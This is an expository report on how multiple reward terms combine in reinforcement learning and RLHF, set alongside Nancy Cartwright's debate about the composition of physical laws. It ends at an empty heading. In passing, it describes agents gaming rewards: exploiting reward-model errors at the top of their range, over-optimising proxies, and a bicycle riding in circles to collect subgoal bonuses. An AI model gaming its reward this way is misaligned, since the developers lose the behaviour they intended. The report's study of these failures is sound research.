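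On a benchmark in ten languages, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way gave correct answers in the right language 28.6% of the time. With a language reward but no hints, the model scored 26.3%. Trained only on accuracy and format, it scored 3.3%, down from 6.0% before training. Rewarding the right language clearly matters, but these comparisons don't isolate the effect of making the reward all-or-nothing.

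Products and all-or-nothing rewards both favour balanced outcomes, which can backfire. In the delivery van example, suppose the short cut across the farmer's field scores (4, 4) for speed and cheapness instead of (8, 8), while the motorway still scores (10, 0) and the back lanes (0, 10). A weighted sum never selects the field, for the same reason that it never selects the careful explanation. A product does select it, because the field scores 16 and the other two routes score 0. Using a product to fix one compositional failure would then cause another, because crossing the field has a drawback that neither term scores.

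### A softer way to require everything at once

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, keep the sum but transform each reward before adding it. Their method suits reward models that learn from comparisons between answers. For each property, a developer chooses a reference answer that is good enough and subtracts its score, a step called centring. If r is the centred score, σ(r) is the estimated probability that people would prefer the new answer to the reference. The combined reward for two properties is

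log σ(r₁) + log σ(r₂)

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the answer most likely to be good in both respects gets the highest total. Suppose one answer has centred scores of 4 for helpfulness and −3 for safety, while another has 0.4 for both. The table shows why the two methods rank them differently.

| Centred scores | Plain sum | Probability of being good on each | Probability of both | Transformed sum |
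|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, −3) | 1.0 | 98%, 5% | 5% | −3.07 |
| (0.4, 0.4) | 0.8 | 60%, 60% | 36% | −1.03 |

The transformation also reduces the incentive to push a score ever higher. Suppose two answers were equally likely before training, one with a 99% chance of beating the reference and the other with 99.9%, and training uses a standard penalty of strength 1 for drifting from the original model. Training on the raw reward makes the second answer ten times as likely as the first, while training on the transformed reward makes it only about 1% more likely. This makes it less worthwhile to exploit small errors in a reward model at the top of its range.

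Wang and colleagues tested the method by training a small version of Google's PaLM 2 model to be helpful and harmless. For the plain sum, they tried nine pairs of weights and kept the best result. They then used a larger reward model that they had not used in training to measure how often answers beat the original model's median on both properties. The transformed sum did better whether the trained model stayed close to the original or moved further away. It also did better when the researchers skipped training and picked the best of up to 191 answers from the original model, so the advantage cannot be due only to how the training algorithm handles the rewards.

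Both steps of the transformation are necessary. In a test on helpfulness alone, centring by itself made no difference, and applying log σ without centring made the results worse. Developers still have to choose a reference for each property, and this choice now affects the balance between properties as a weight would. Lowering the reference for helpfulness makes that property easier to satisfy, which shifts training toward improving safety.

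The method assumes that, for a given prompt and answer, judgements of one property are independent of judgements of the others. Without such an assumption, the separate probabilities do not determine the joint one. If an answer has a 60% chance of being good in each of two respects, the chance that it is good in both could be anything from 20% to 60%. If the two judgements are independent, it is 36%. If two reward models measure nearly the same thing, the true joint probability is close to 60%, but the method would still compute 36%, in effect counting that property twice.

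The requirement is also weak when an answer is far below both references, because log σ(r) is then close to r. Scores of (−2, −8) and (−5, −5) have transformed sums of −10.1 and −10.0, so a very unsafe answer ranks only slightly below one that is moderately bad in both respects. The references therefore need to be set at levels the model can reach. Like other products, the method does not protect features that no reward term measures.

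### Limits instead of weights

Instead of deciding how much safety is worth in units of helpfulness, a developer can maximise helpfulness and require a minimum level of safety. Training then gives each requirement an adjustable weight, known as a Lagrange multiplier. For a minimum θ and a current average score v, each update changes the multiplier μ to

μ + η·(θ − v), or 0 if that is negative

where η sets the size of the adjustment. If the minimum is 0.50, the current average is 0.40 and η is 2, the weight rises by 0.20. Once the average exceeds 0.50, the weight starts to fall. The developer chooses the level to reach, and training finds the weight.

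A minimum of 5 for safety would prevent the sudden loss of safety in the earlier example of cautious and blunt styles, because a model that was always blunt would score 0. But the limit usually applies to the average score, so a model could meet it by answering cautiously half the time and bluntly the other half. The limit has to apply to each answer to protect every user.

A developer may also want to cap a reward, because a reward model is reliable only up to a certain score. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, studied this using GPT-2 to write the next line of an everyday conversation. One reward, METEOR, measured how closely the wording matched the line a person had written. The other measured whether the two lines had the same intent, such as asking a question or giving information. To avoid the cost of human ratings,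 the researchers judged overall quality by averaging other measures of the wording's quality and diversity.

They first trained models on each reward alone, with no penalty for moving away from the original model. In both cases, quality rose with the reward and then fell. They call the reward level where quality peaks the *proxy point*. They then used the same runs to fit a surface that predicts quality from both rewards together. The surface peaked at different reward levels from the two separate proxy points.

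Moskovitz and colleagues attribute the difference to correlation between the rewards. In an invented example of how this could happen, quality is s − s²/20, where s is the sum of two rewards, so quality peaks when s is 10. If training on either reward alone leaves the other at 0, each reward's proxy point is 10. If the second reward instead rises half as fast as the first, quality peaks when the first reaches 6.7. If both rise equally in a joint run, each should stop at 5. A developer who measured each proxy point separately as 10 and then trained both rewards up to that level would end up with s = 20 and a quality of 0.

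The experiment is limited evidence that correlation caused the shift, because it uses only one pair of rewards and does not vary how strongly they are correlated. The joint proxy point is also a prediction from the fitted surface, and none of the single-reward runs reached it. Even if something else caused the shift, limits measured one reward at a time may be wrong for a joint run.

Moskovitz and colleagues considered several ways of using the proxy points as limits. One maximises the weighted sum while keeping each reward at or below its point. Another keeps the model as close as possible to the original while requiring each reward to reach at least its point. But a reward with only a minimum may rise past its point as training raises the others. A third version requires each reward to settle exactly at its point, so training pushes a reward back down if it overshoots. The researchers report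 that constrained training kept the rewards within their useful range and improved the measured quality.

The developer still needs a trustworthy measure of quality to find the proxy points. Moskovitz and colleagues find them either by fitting a surface to several training runs or by searching during a single run. Both methods repeatedly check the model against the quality measure. Wang and colleagues' transformation does not need such checks to set its references, as they point out.

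Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, argue that methods like Moskovitz and colleagues' limit on the reward keep a model too close to where it started, without taking into account which answers the reward model can judge reliably. They call an answer unsupported if it contains a token that, by their estimate, could not have come next in the reward model's training data. When they compared answers the model gave during training with answers from the original model, their reward model agreed with a stronger one on 75.9% of pairs with supported answers and 58.1% of pairs with unsupported ones, where guessing would give 50%.

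Dai and colleagues therefore give the lowest possible value to any unsupported token and leave the values of other tokens unchanged. The model can move far from its starting point if it stays among answers that the reward model can score reliably. This prevented over-optimisation better than the alternatives they tried, but they tested it with only one reward model at a time. With several, the model might have to stay among answers that all of them can score reliably, and that range could be narrow if the reward models' training data differed.

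### Combining behaviours instead of rewards

Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose an algorithm, Multitask Inverse Reward Design, that simulates agents optimising each reward separately and mixes records of their behaviour, for example 30% from one and 70% from the other. It then infers a reward that would lead a nearly optimal agent to match the average features of the mixture. Repeating this with other proportions produces a range of candidate rewards. An agent can use this range to keep its options open and to ask people what they want when the candidates conflict.

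For the delivery company in the original example, an equal mixture of motorway and back lanes has average features of (5, 5, 1), where the 1 means that the van always stays on public roads, as it does in every mixture of the two routes. The inferred reward must therefore give public roads enough weight to keep the van off the field, although neither original reward gave them any. Krasheninnikov and colleagues prove that optimising any of the candidate rewards achieves at least as much true value as the worse of the two original behaviours.

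This method prevents harmful new behaviours, but it also rules out useful ones. The proof assumes that true value is a weighted sum of the features, so the value of a mixture always lies between the values of the two original behaviours and can never exceed the higher one. For the cleaning robot, an equal mixture of vacuuming and standing still scores 5 for cleanliness and 5 for quiet, while sweeping scores 7 and 6. In NetHack, neither reward alone led the agent to the oracle, so no mixture of those two behaviours would find it either.

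A variant of the algorithm allows for errors in the original rewards by taking the weight on each feature from either reward. For the van, the original rewards are [1, 0, 0] and [0, 1, 0], so one possible result is their plain sum, [1, 1, 0], which sends the van across the field. Allowing more possible rewards therefore removes the protection that made the original algorithm attractive.

The researchers tested both versions only in a small simulated kitchen. In one test, one reward strongly favoured cake, the other strongly favoured toast, and both slightly favoured pasta. The original algorithm led the agent to make dough, which it needed for both cake and toast. But this used up flour that could have gone into pasta, so it would have been a mistake if people had really wanted pasta. The researchers also warn that inferring a reward for every mixture could take too much computation in realistic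 environments.

Another approach trains a separate learner, or advisor, for each reward. Romain Laroche and colleagues analysed such systems in 2017 under the name *multi-advisor reinforcement learning*. Each advisor estimates how much of its own reward will follow each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest total. Adding the estimates can leave the agent stuck even when each advisor would guide it well alone.

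Suppose an agent stands where three corridors meet, with a piece of fruit two steps down each. Each fruit gives a reward of 1, and the discount factor is 0.9, so a fruit's discounted value is 0.9 if the agent reaches it on its second step, 0.81 on the third and 0.729 on the fourth. Each advisor is responsible for one fruit and assumes that, after the next action, the agent will go straight to that fruit.

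| Next action | First advisor | Second advisor | Third advisor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter the first corridor | 0.900 | 0.729 | 0.729 | 2.36 |
| Stay at the junction | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.810 | 2.43 |

The other two corridors also have totals of 2.36, so the agent stays where it is. Nothing has changed at the next step, so it stays there forever and never collects any fruit. An agent that followed any one advisor would have collected a fruit in two steps. This compositional failure meets even *Motif*'s stricter definition, since each reward leads to acceptable behaviour by itself.

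The sum of the rewards does not favour waiting, because waiting forever earns 0. The error comes from adding estimates that assume different policies. Returns add for a fixed policy, but no single policy can go straight to three fruits in three directions. If each advisor predicts its reward under the policy the agent will follow, the estimates add up correctly, and all three estimates for waiting forever are 0. But each advisor then needs information about everything that affects the agent's choices, including the other fruit, which makes separate learners less useful. An agent that gets these estimates right and finds the best policy is also maximising the sum of the rewards, so it will still take any harmful shortcut that the sum favours.

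## What do philosophers say about laws that hold singly but not together?

Laws of physics also seem to fail in combination, at least if a law is supposed to describe what happens. In *Do the Laws of Physics State the Facts?* (1980, revised 1983), the philosopher Nancy Cartwright argued that the fundamental laws are false when read this way, because two of them often apply to the same bodies, which then behave as neither law describes. Most of her critics want to save the laws but disagree about what to give up to do so.

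### Two charged bodies

Newton's law of gravity gives the attraction between two bodies as Gmm′/r², where m and m′ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Coulomb's law gives the electric force between charges q and q′ as qq′/r² in suitable units. Suppose two bodies have like charges, which repel, and that gravity gives an attraction of 3 and Coulomb's law a repulsion of 5. The bodies accelerate apart as they would under a single force of 2, which neither law gives. Inside an atom the mismatch is far greater, because the electric force between an electron and a proton is about 10³⁹ times as strong as gravity.

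Cartwright accepts as true a version of the law with an added condition: if no forces other than gravity are at work, two bodies attract each other with a force of Gmm′/r². But this version doesn't apply to the charged pair, so it can't help explain why they accelerate as if under a force of 2 and not 5, even though physicists cite gravity to explain that acceleration.

Cartwright argues that a law can explain a complex case only if it has the same content in combination with other laws as it has alone. But to be true, the law must describe what actually happens, and when laws combine, what happens differs from what each describes alone. She concludes that physicists have to trade truth against explanatory power.

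Earman, Roberts and Smith argue that an "other things being equal" clause is philosophically interesting only if nobody can spell it out, and they question whether physics contains real examples. Anyone can spell out the condition on the law of gravity, but that condition rules out most of the cases in which people need the law.

One could instead write a single law for bodies that have both mass and charge. Cartwright calls this a "super law" and agrees that physicists can write one here. But for many complex phenomena nobody has one, and a super law may explain very little. For example, if someone asks why the quail in the garden bobs its head as it walks, "they all do" is true but unhelpful. Even a good super law would leave out how gravity and electricity each contribute to the motion.

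### Mill on mechanics and chemistry

John Stuart Mill proposed an answer in *A System of Logic* (1843), under the name "composition of causes". Suppose one force would carry a body 3 metres north in a given time, and another would carry it 4 metres east in the same time. According to Mill, the two forces together take the body to the place it would have reached if they had acted one after the other, which is 5 metres from the start. He wrote that both causes have their full effect. Christoph Schmidt-Petri, in a chapter of *Nancy Cartwright's Philosophy of Science* (edited by Hartmann, Hoefer and Bovens, 2008), discusses another of Mill's examples, in which a stream runs into a reservoir while a drain lets out the same amount of water. The water level doesn't change, but Mill holds that the stream and the drain each still obey their own law.

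Mill contrasted these cases with chemistry. When substances combine chemically, most of the regularities they followed separately no longer hold, and people can find out what the compound will do only by experiment. For instance, hydrogen burns and oxygen feeds a flame, but water puts fires out. Mill thought this was why people can deduce results from the separate laws in mechanics but not in chemistry.

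### Why Cartwright denies component forces

Cartwright agrees that physicists add forces when they calculate, but she denies that this addition happens in nature. In her view, the only force acting between the charged bodies is the total, or *resultant*, force of 2. She considers the *component* forces, the attraction of 3 and the repulsion of 5, only a figure of speech.

She objects to Mill that a body moving north-east the whole time never moves due north, so a northward motion cannot be part of its motion. The problem is clearer when two equal forces pull a body in opposite directions. The body stays where it is, but on Mill's account the forces have moved it several feet to the left and several feet to the right. Jessica Wilson, in *The Causal Argument Against Component Forces* (2009), points out that this argument concerns only motions. Even if one motion cannot be part of another, the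 forces that cause them might still be related as part and whole.

Cartwright's other example is the ground state of the carbon atom, which has five energy levels. Textbooks derive them in three steps. A rough calculation that averages the repulsion between electrons gives a single level. A more exact treatment of the electric forces gives three. The spin of the electrons then splits the lowest of these into three, which makes five. That lowest level is not among the five that occur, so it can hardly be part of the result. Physicists can truly claim only that the electric forces would produce three levels if nothing else were at work. Cartwright thinks this fact matters to the explanation, but she knows of no theory of explanation that shows how levels that would occur in other circumstances explain the ones in a real atom.

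In *Cartwright on laws and composition* (2001), David Spurrett replies that a sum does not have to contain its parts. If physicists set the effect of spin to zero in the full calculation, they get the three levels back, and he thinks that is enough. He compares Cartwright to a bank customer who insists on withdrawing the same notes and coins she deposited.

### Replies that keep the component forces

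Lewis Creary replied to Cartwright in 1981 that the component forces are real and the resultant is a mathematical fiction. Spurrett explains that Creary distinguished laws of causal influence, which determine what forces are present, from laws of causal action, which determine what those forces do together. In the example, the attraction of 3 and the repulsion of 5 both exist, so both force laws are literally true, and Newton's second law then gives the acceleration. But Creary has to deny that the resultant force of 2 exists.

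One of Cartwright's two objections in the 1983 version of her essay is that general laws of action are rare outside mechanics. Fick's law, for example, gives the rate at which a substance spreads through a mixture when its concentration is uneven. Uneven temperature drives an additional flow, which physicists account for by adding a term to the law. That correction works for this pair of causes but not for just any pair. So Creary's laws of influence might be true, but most predictions would depend on a patchwork of special rules. Spurrett doesn't see this as a problem for Creary, who claimed only that the laws of influence are true, not that anyone can always calculate their joint effect.

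Cartwright also objects that Creary's method introduces too many entities. When two causes together produce something unlike the effect of either, he has to suppose that each first produces an intermediate influence. She would accept such influences if experiments revealed them, but she suspects that many are "shadow occurrences" standing in for effects that nobody can find.

In *A Realist Theory of Science* (1975), Roy Bhaskar treated laws as statements about tendencies and distinguished exercising a tendency from fulfilling it. An airliner locked in its hangar has the power to fly at 600 miles an hour but is not exercising it. Spurrett adds the example of an aspirin that does whatever aspirins do while the headache persists. The drug exercises its power without fulfilling it. Gravity between the charged bodies would likewise be exercised but not fulfilled. On Bhaskar's view, a tendency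 can be at work without anything visibly happening, so a law does not describe outcomes.

Spurrett combines these replies. He points out that the law of gravity gives a force rather than a motion, so it was a mistake to test the law against how the bodies end up moving. He agrees with Cartwright that laws rarely describe what actually happens, but he denies that this makes them false. His most persuasive case is a charged body that hangs motionless above the ground because an upward electric force cancels its weight. If the component forces exist, their balance explains why the body stays still. If only the resultant exists, there is no force on the body, and it is hard to explain why the body would fall if it lost its charge.

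### Can both kinds of force exist?

Wilson thinks Cartwright was right to reject component forces but needed a better argument. Suppose the attraction of 3, the repulsion of 5 and the resultant of 2 all exist. The resultant alone is enough to produce the acceleration, and so are the other two forces together. The acceleration would then have two complete and separate causes, which Wilson regards as unacceptable. Treating the component forces as parts of the resultant would avoid the duplication, but a part should not be larger than the whole or point the other way. Here the repulsion is larger than the resultant, and the attraction points in the opposite direction. So either the component forces or the resultant does not exist.

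Wilson keeps the resultant for two reasons. Newton's second law, F = ma, contains a single force, and she argues that physicists normally understand it that way. People also seem to feel resultants. Someone on a spinning fairground ride, for example, feels a single force pinning them to the wall.

Two evenly matched arm wrestlers are a harder case for Wilson. The resultant force on each hand is zero both before and during the contest, but the wrestlers can feel the difference. She replies that the contest also changes other things, such as stored energy and the positions of parts of the body, and that these changes may account for the feeling. She thinks a resultant of zero is enough to explain why a body stays still.

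Her view also has a drawback, since Coulomb's law no longer describes a force that is present between the charged bodies. She suggests two ways that citing the law could still explain their motion. The law may describe what would happen if only electricity were acting, and further laws may connect such cases to the combined one. Or it may describe a stable disposition that appears as a force in isolation and as something else in combination.

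In *On Component Forces in Physics*, Darrell Rowbottom accepts that component and resultant forces cannot both exist, but he holds that the components do. He notes that a popular university textbook writes Newton's second law with a sum of forces, not a single one. He also traces the idea of a component force to pre-Newtonian work on levers, weights and taut strings.

Rowbottom's main argument is the practical one that people can detect a force with a spring, so wherever they find a stretched or compressed spring, they have found a force. Two compressed springs at right angles will push a cylinder away, but a third spring fixed at 45 degrees between them can hold it still. Rowbottom counts three forces on the motionless cylinder, one for each spring, and no resultant. To answer Wilson's argument from experience, he imagines two boxing gloves that punch equally hard, one driven by a single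 spring and the other by two weaker springs side by side. Nobody could tell them apart by being hit, so feeling one force is poor evidence that only one is acting.

Rowbottom claims only that some component forces exist, and he admits that it may be impossible to tell which ones are acting in a given case. His test is also less decisive for Cartwright's own example, which has no springs to count. He takes his definition of force from the physicist Percy Bridgman, who extended it to any accelerating body by asking what spring force would produce the same acceleration in empty space. For the charged bodies, the answer is a single force of 2.

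### Laws as dispositions

A *disposition*, such as fragility, is a property defined by what a thing tends to do in given conditions. If laws describe dispositions, the law of gravity can be true of the charged bodies because they have the power to produce an attraction of 3, whatever the resulting force is. Cartwright considered this idea in her original essay but found no existing account of causal powers promising. Creary called it a non-starter because a power that two bodies fail to exercise cannot explain how fast they move apart.

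Cartwright later adopted a version of the idea. In *What makes a capacity a disposition?* (2007), she reads the law of gravity as ascribing a *capacity*, her word for a stable power to contribute to an effect, whatever else is acting. On this reading, a body of mass M has a capacity of strength GMm/r² to move a body of mass m towards itself.

Cartwright's later account in *Causal powers* distinguishes a power, the contribution it makes when exercised, and the overall result. She can therefore answer Creary that gravity between the charged bodies still contributes an attraction of 3, even though the overall result is that the bodies move apart.

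Something can contribute to a result without supplying a separate part of it. Cartwright's example is an electrical circuit, illustrated here with invented numbers. Suppose a resistor, a coil and a capacitor are connected in series to an alternating supply of 10 volts, and oppose the current by 3, 6 and 2 ohms. The effects of the coil and the capacitor partly cancel, so the total opposition is √(3² + (6 − 2)²) = 5 ohms. The current is therefore 2 amps, which is not the sum of three smaller currents, one from each component.

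It is debatable how much contributions differ from the component forces that Cartwright once rejected. Spurrett notes that by 1999 she was writing that a charge always "contributes" the same force, which seems to grant much of what her critics wanted. Cartwright and Spurrett still disagree about laws. Cartwright uses "law" only for regularities, which she thinks arise only in suitable arrangements of things. Spurrett replies that such arrangements produce regularities only because true laws already hold in them.

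Andreas Hüttemann reaches a similar view in *Laws and Dispositions* (1998). His example is the carbon monoxide molecule, which physicists treat as a rotating system combined with an oscillating one. They calculate the energy levels of each as if the other were absent and then combine the results. Experiments can measure only the combined levels, so the law for rotating systems does not describe anything observed in the molecule. Hüttemann concludes that the law describes how a rotating system behaves in isolation. Physicists can still apply it to the molecule because the rotating part keeps its disposition to behave that way, even when it cannot do so. His account has two items instead of Cartwright's three, since he thinks that a "contribution" is only another name for the disposition.

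How could anyone know that a disposition exists if it never fully shows itself? Hüttemann answers that some dispositions show themselves by degrees. There is a law for the specific heat of pure lithium fluoride crystals (the heat needed to warm them by one degree), but he assumes that no such crystal has ever been perfectly pure. Physicists can still measure impure samples and extrapolate. For example, if samples with 3%, 2% and 1% impurities gave values of 10.6, 10.4 and 10.2, a pure crystal should give 10.0. Fragility doesn't allow this, because a glass either breaks or stays whole. Hüttemann also acknowledges that the account works only when the parts of a system do not interact, which may not be the most common case in physics.

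### How a disposition can be masked

A disposition may fail to show because something else offsets its contribution. This happens with the charged body hanging above the ground, which gravity still pulls on as strongly as ever. A disposition may also fail to show because something prevents it from producing its usual effect in the first place, which philosophers call *masking*. For example, a glass packed in thick padding is still fragile but does not break when someone drops it, so "fragile" cannot simply mean "would break if dropped". Cartwright allows for such interference and says it may weaken a contribution, distort it or stop the power from acting at all.

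Masking could become an excuse for keeping any law, because a defender could always blame a failed prediction on a hidden mask. Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey proposed a safeguard in 1995, which Hüttemann considers compatible with his own view. Anyone who keeps a law despite an exception must be able to explain the exception by an independent factor, one supported by other evidence. For example, a gas may depart from the ideal gas law because of electrical attraction between its molecules, and physicists can look for other evidence of that attraction.

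### What it takes to predict a result

We can't predict anything from even a complete list of dispositions without a composition law, a rule that gives the joint result from the separate contributions. For example, an attraction of 3 and a repulsion of 5 don't determine how the bodies will move without a rule for combining them. In Cartwright's miniature theory of mechanics, one principle gives gravity's contribution to a body's acceleration, another gives the electric contribution, and a third makes the total acceleration their vector sum. Creary, Wilson and Hüttemann also need such a rule, whichever forces they believe are real.

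Scientists have to discover the rule by investigation, and it may not be the one they expect. Spurrett mentions the formula for adding velocities in special relativity as a scientific achievement in its own right. If a spaceship moves away at half the speed of light and fires a probe forward at half the speed of light relative to itself, the probe recedes at 0.8 times the speed of light, rather than the full speed of light. In other cases there may be no general rule to find. Cartwright quotes the economist Kevin Hoover, who observes that a gear need not show its capacity in the same way in a car's transmission as in a drill press.

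To predict a result, we also need a way to tell which powers are present, and some assurance that nothing is masking them and nothing else will affect the result. Cartwright's miniature theory is perfectly reliable in an imaginary world that contains only masses and charges. But it has no term for earthquakes, and a small earthquake can disturb the paths of particles in a real accelerator.

The need for a composition law also affects how much support Cartwright can draw from Mill. In a 1989 book, she told readers to treat his "tendency" and her "capacity" as synonyms, at least to begin with. Schmidt-Petri doubts that Mill believed in anything so general. Mill wrote of tendencies only where causes combine as they do in mechanics, and only after experience had shown that the causes produce the same result acting together as they do acting one after another. He did not use the word for chemical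 combination, and Schmidt-Petri thinks it would not fit there. If substances A and B form X by themselves but form Y when C is present, it seems wrong to say that A and B still tended to form X and that C prevented it. Mill also denied that a capacity is a real thing existing in objects.

In her published reply, Cartwright accepts that Schmidt-Petri is probably right about Mill. She still believes in capacities, for her own reasons. Mill's view requires regularities that scientists can state without mentioning powers or interferences, and she does not think physics or economics contains them.

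## Should a reward term be read as describing an outcome or as a disposition?

Reward terms raise the same puzzle as force laws, which is whether each one describes an outcome or a disposition. In the delivery example, a program rewarded for speed takes the motorway, one rewarded for low cost takes the back lanes, and one rewarded for both drives across a farmer's field. If each term describes what the program will do, both descriptions are false once the terms are combined. They can both still be true if each term describes only what the program is disposed to do.

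Cartwright made her argument about physics, and there appears to be no published work that applies it to reward functions. The comparison is this report's own, and nobody cited below has endorsed it.

### The two readings

On the *outcome reading*, a reward term describes what the trained system will bring about. A term that gives a point for every answer under 200 tokens is then a prediction that the system will write answers under 200 tokens. On the *dispositional reading*, the term tends to shift training towards short answers, and the finished system reflects this shift only if the other terms allow it. If a heavily weighted correctness term requires long answers and the model keeps writing them, the prediction is false, but it may still be true that the length term tends to shift training towards short answers.

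A reward can also express what someone wants. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) defines the true reward function as the designer's preferences over outcomes, however those outcomes come about. The outcome reading treats these preferences as a forecast, so it assumes both that the reward ranks outcomes correctly and that training finds the policy the reward ranks highest.

### What the reward hypothesis supports

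The best case for the outcome reading starts from the *reward hypothesis* of Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. It says that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) worked out what must be true of a person's goals for this to be correct. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories and between lotteries over histories. A history is a sequence of observations and actions.

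Four of their conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice. Given any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. If the person prefers A to B and B to C, they also prefer A to C. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin toss for an apple or chocolate to the same toss for a banana or chocolate. And if B ranks between A and C, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B.

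The fifth condition, temporal γ-indifference, is that adding the same step t to the start of two histories must multiply the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(t), which depends only on the step. Suppose someone prefers a week in Rome to a week in Oslo by 10 units, and γ is 0.9 for a day of travel. If that day of travel comes before both weeks, they must prefer Rome by 9 units.

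Preferences meet all five conditions if and only if some reward r and discount γ give every history a value u such that

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)·u(h)

and the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected value. A reward of this kind also ranks policies, through the histories they produce.

Some goals don't meet the conditions. For example, a caretaker robot might pass two doors in turn, over and over, for an owner who wants exactly one of them open. If the reward depends only on the current door and what the robot does there, each policy's return is the sum of a contribution from each door. The two acceptable policies (open–shut and shut–open) then have the same combined return as the two unacceptable ones (open–open and shut–shut), so they cannot both score higher than both of the others. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gave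 a counterexample with this structure, which Bowling and colleagues attribute to a violation of the fifth condition. A reward can express the owner's goal if the robot's state also records what it did at the previous door.

Limits of the kind described in the section on remedies can also break the conditions. Suppose a developer wants the most helpful system whose average safety is at least 0. Policy A scores 2 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, and policy B scores 5 and −1, so the developer prefers A because B falls below the safety limit. If each is mixed half and half with a third policy that scores 0 and 3, the mixture with A scores 1 and 1.5, and the mixture with B scores 2.5 and 1. Both mixtures meet the limit, so the developer now prefers the one with B because it is more helpful. The apple-and-banana condition forbids this reversal, so no single fixed reward can fully express the developer's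 goal.

Where the conditions hold, a complete reward function expresses the whole goal, but neither paper claims that training will achieve it. Abel, Dabney and colleagues explicitly ignore the reward's role in shaping the learning process, and Bowling and colleagues distinguish between expressing a goal and the behaviour that emerges in pursuing it. The small model that learned to give negative answers is an example of this difference, since its objective ranked a much better policy higher.

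### From the whole objective to a single term

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) bears on whether the reward hypothesis also supports reading each term as a description of an outcome. It compares a reward function to a sentence, whose form differs from its meaning. The numbers are the form, and the preference between policies is the meaning. A reward of 7 therefore means nothing by itself, and two reward functions mean the same thing if they rank policies in the same order.

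By this standard, tripling a reward term leaves its meaning unchanged when it is the only term, but not when it is added to others. The cleaning robot scored 10 for cleanliness and 0 for quiet by vacuuming, 0 and 10 by standing still, and 7 and 6 by sweeping, so sweeping had the highest total. If the designer triples the cleanliness scores, their order stays the same, but the totals become 30 for vacuuming, 27 for sweeping and 10 for standing still, so the robot vacuums. A term's contribution to a sum depends on the size of its scores, which its ranking of policies leaves out.

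The inference also fails in the other direction, because the goal expressed by the complete objective does not determine what each term would produce alone. If 5 of sweeping's points in the original scores move from quiet to cleanliness, sweeping scores 12 on cleanliness and 1 on quiet. Every total stays the same, so the complete objective still expresses the same goal. But a robot trained on cleanliness alone would now sweep instead of vacuum.

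The reward hypothesis supports reading a complete objective as describing an outcome, but it doesn't support reading the objective's individual terms that way. Abel and Ho make a related point with the example of a rat whose goal in one situation is to reach a big cheese and a small blue one, and in another is to reach the big cheese and a small pink one. Averaging the best paths for the two goals might send the rat straight to the big cheese, past both small ones, whereas the best path for the combined goal collects all three.

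A reward term often does describe what a system would do if trained on that term alone, and a defender of the outcome reading could fall back on this weaker claim. But the claim then covers only the single-term trials, like a law of gravity that applies only when no other force is acting. The developer can't use it to predict the result of the joint run, which is the one they intend to use.

### Reward as something that shapes the learner

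The strongest support for reading a reward term as a disposition comes from *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), in which the AI researcher Alex Turner (TurnTrout) argued that researchers had mistaken a training signal for a goal. In one example, someone goes out for pizza with friends, and the taste triggers a reward in the brain. Learning then strengthens the thoughts that led to the bite, such as "the pizza shop is nearby", and few of these thoughts are about reward. Similarly, if a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a can, training strengthens the computations that led the robot to recognise the trash and carry it there.

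Turner concluded that agents trained with methods that use reward to adjust a policy directly will not come to value the reward signal primarily and for its own sake. Turner also concluded that the reward function for such agents "chisels" ways of thinking into a network and should not be understood as a utility function, which expresses how good outcomes are. *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* adds that the reward function need not resemble the ways of thinking it produces, just as a chisel need not look like the finished statue.

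Only the second conclusion bears directly on how to read a reward term, and it can be right even if the first is wrong. Turner still holds both conclusions but has given up one argument for the first, which was that a system has no information about reward early in training, so there is no reasoning about reward for training to strengthen. Language models, however, have already been trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins.

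Reward shaping is good evidence for the second conclusion, and Turner mentions it in a footnote as the most prominent counterexample to the idea that rewards represent final preferences. A potential-based bonus changes every policy's return by the same amount, so it expresses no preference between policies and, on the outcome reading, describes nothing. But it can determine whether an agent learns a task in a reasonable time. The technique remains in use. *Stochastic Dynamics on Persistence Diagram Space via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which trains an agent to edit summaries of the shape of data, offers it as a way to give feedback before the end of a run.

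Marklund and colleagues quote a textbook passage that takes the opposite view. It warns designers against using reward to teach an agent how to achieve a goal, because the agent may collect the rewards for subgoals without ever reaching the goal. The bicycle that rode in circles shows that the warning is sound for many bonuses. But other rewards for progress do help agents learn, which would be hard to explain if a reward only described an outcome.

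Marklund and colleagues also cite a reward that gives a correct ranking but works badly for training. The *optimal advantage* measures how far each action falls short of the best one available. Using it as the reward leaves the best policies unchanged, but in experiments from 2024, agents trained on a learned approximation of it did poorly.

A short proof earlier showed that if training finds the best policy each time, raising a term's weight never lowers that term's own return, whatever other terms are in the sum. This effect on the best policy resembles one of Cartwright's capacities. Turner's argument concerns a different effect, the one a reward has on a learner during training, and a term can have one effect without the other. A potential-based bonus may strongly affect learning, but changing its weight never changes which policy is best. The oracle reward in NetHack, by contrast, dominated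 the total for any policy that succeeded, but an agent that had never succeeded could learn nothing from it.

Some engineers already define their task in a way that suits the dispositional reading. *RDA* (2026) describes reward design as the search for the reward

R\* that maximises S(L(E, R), I)

Here I is an instruction, E is the environment, L is the learning algorithm, and S scores how well the trained policy follows the instruction. The desired outcome enters the formula through I and S. The reward is an input to training, and the designer judges it by the policy it produces. A reward that looked nothing like the instruction would be the right choice if it produced the right policy.

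### Who optimises for reward?

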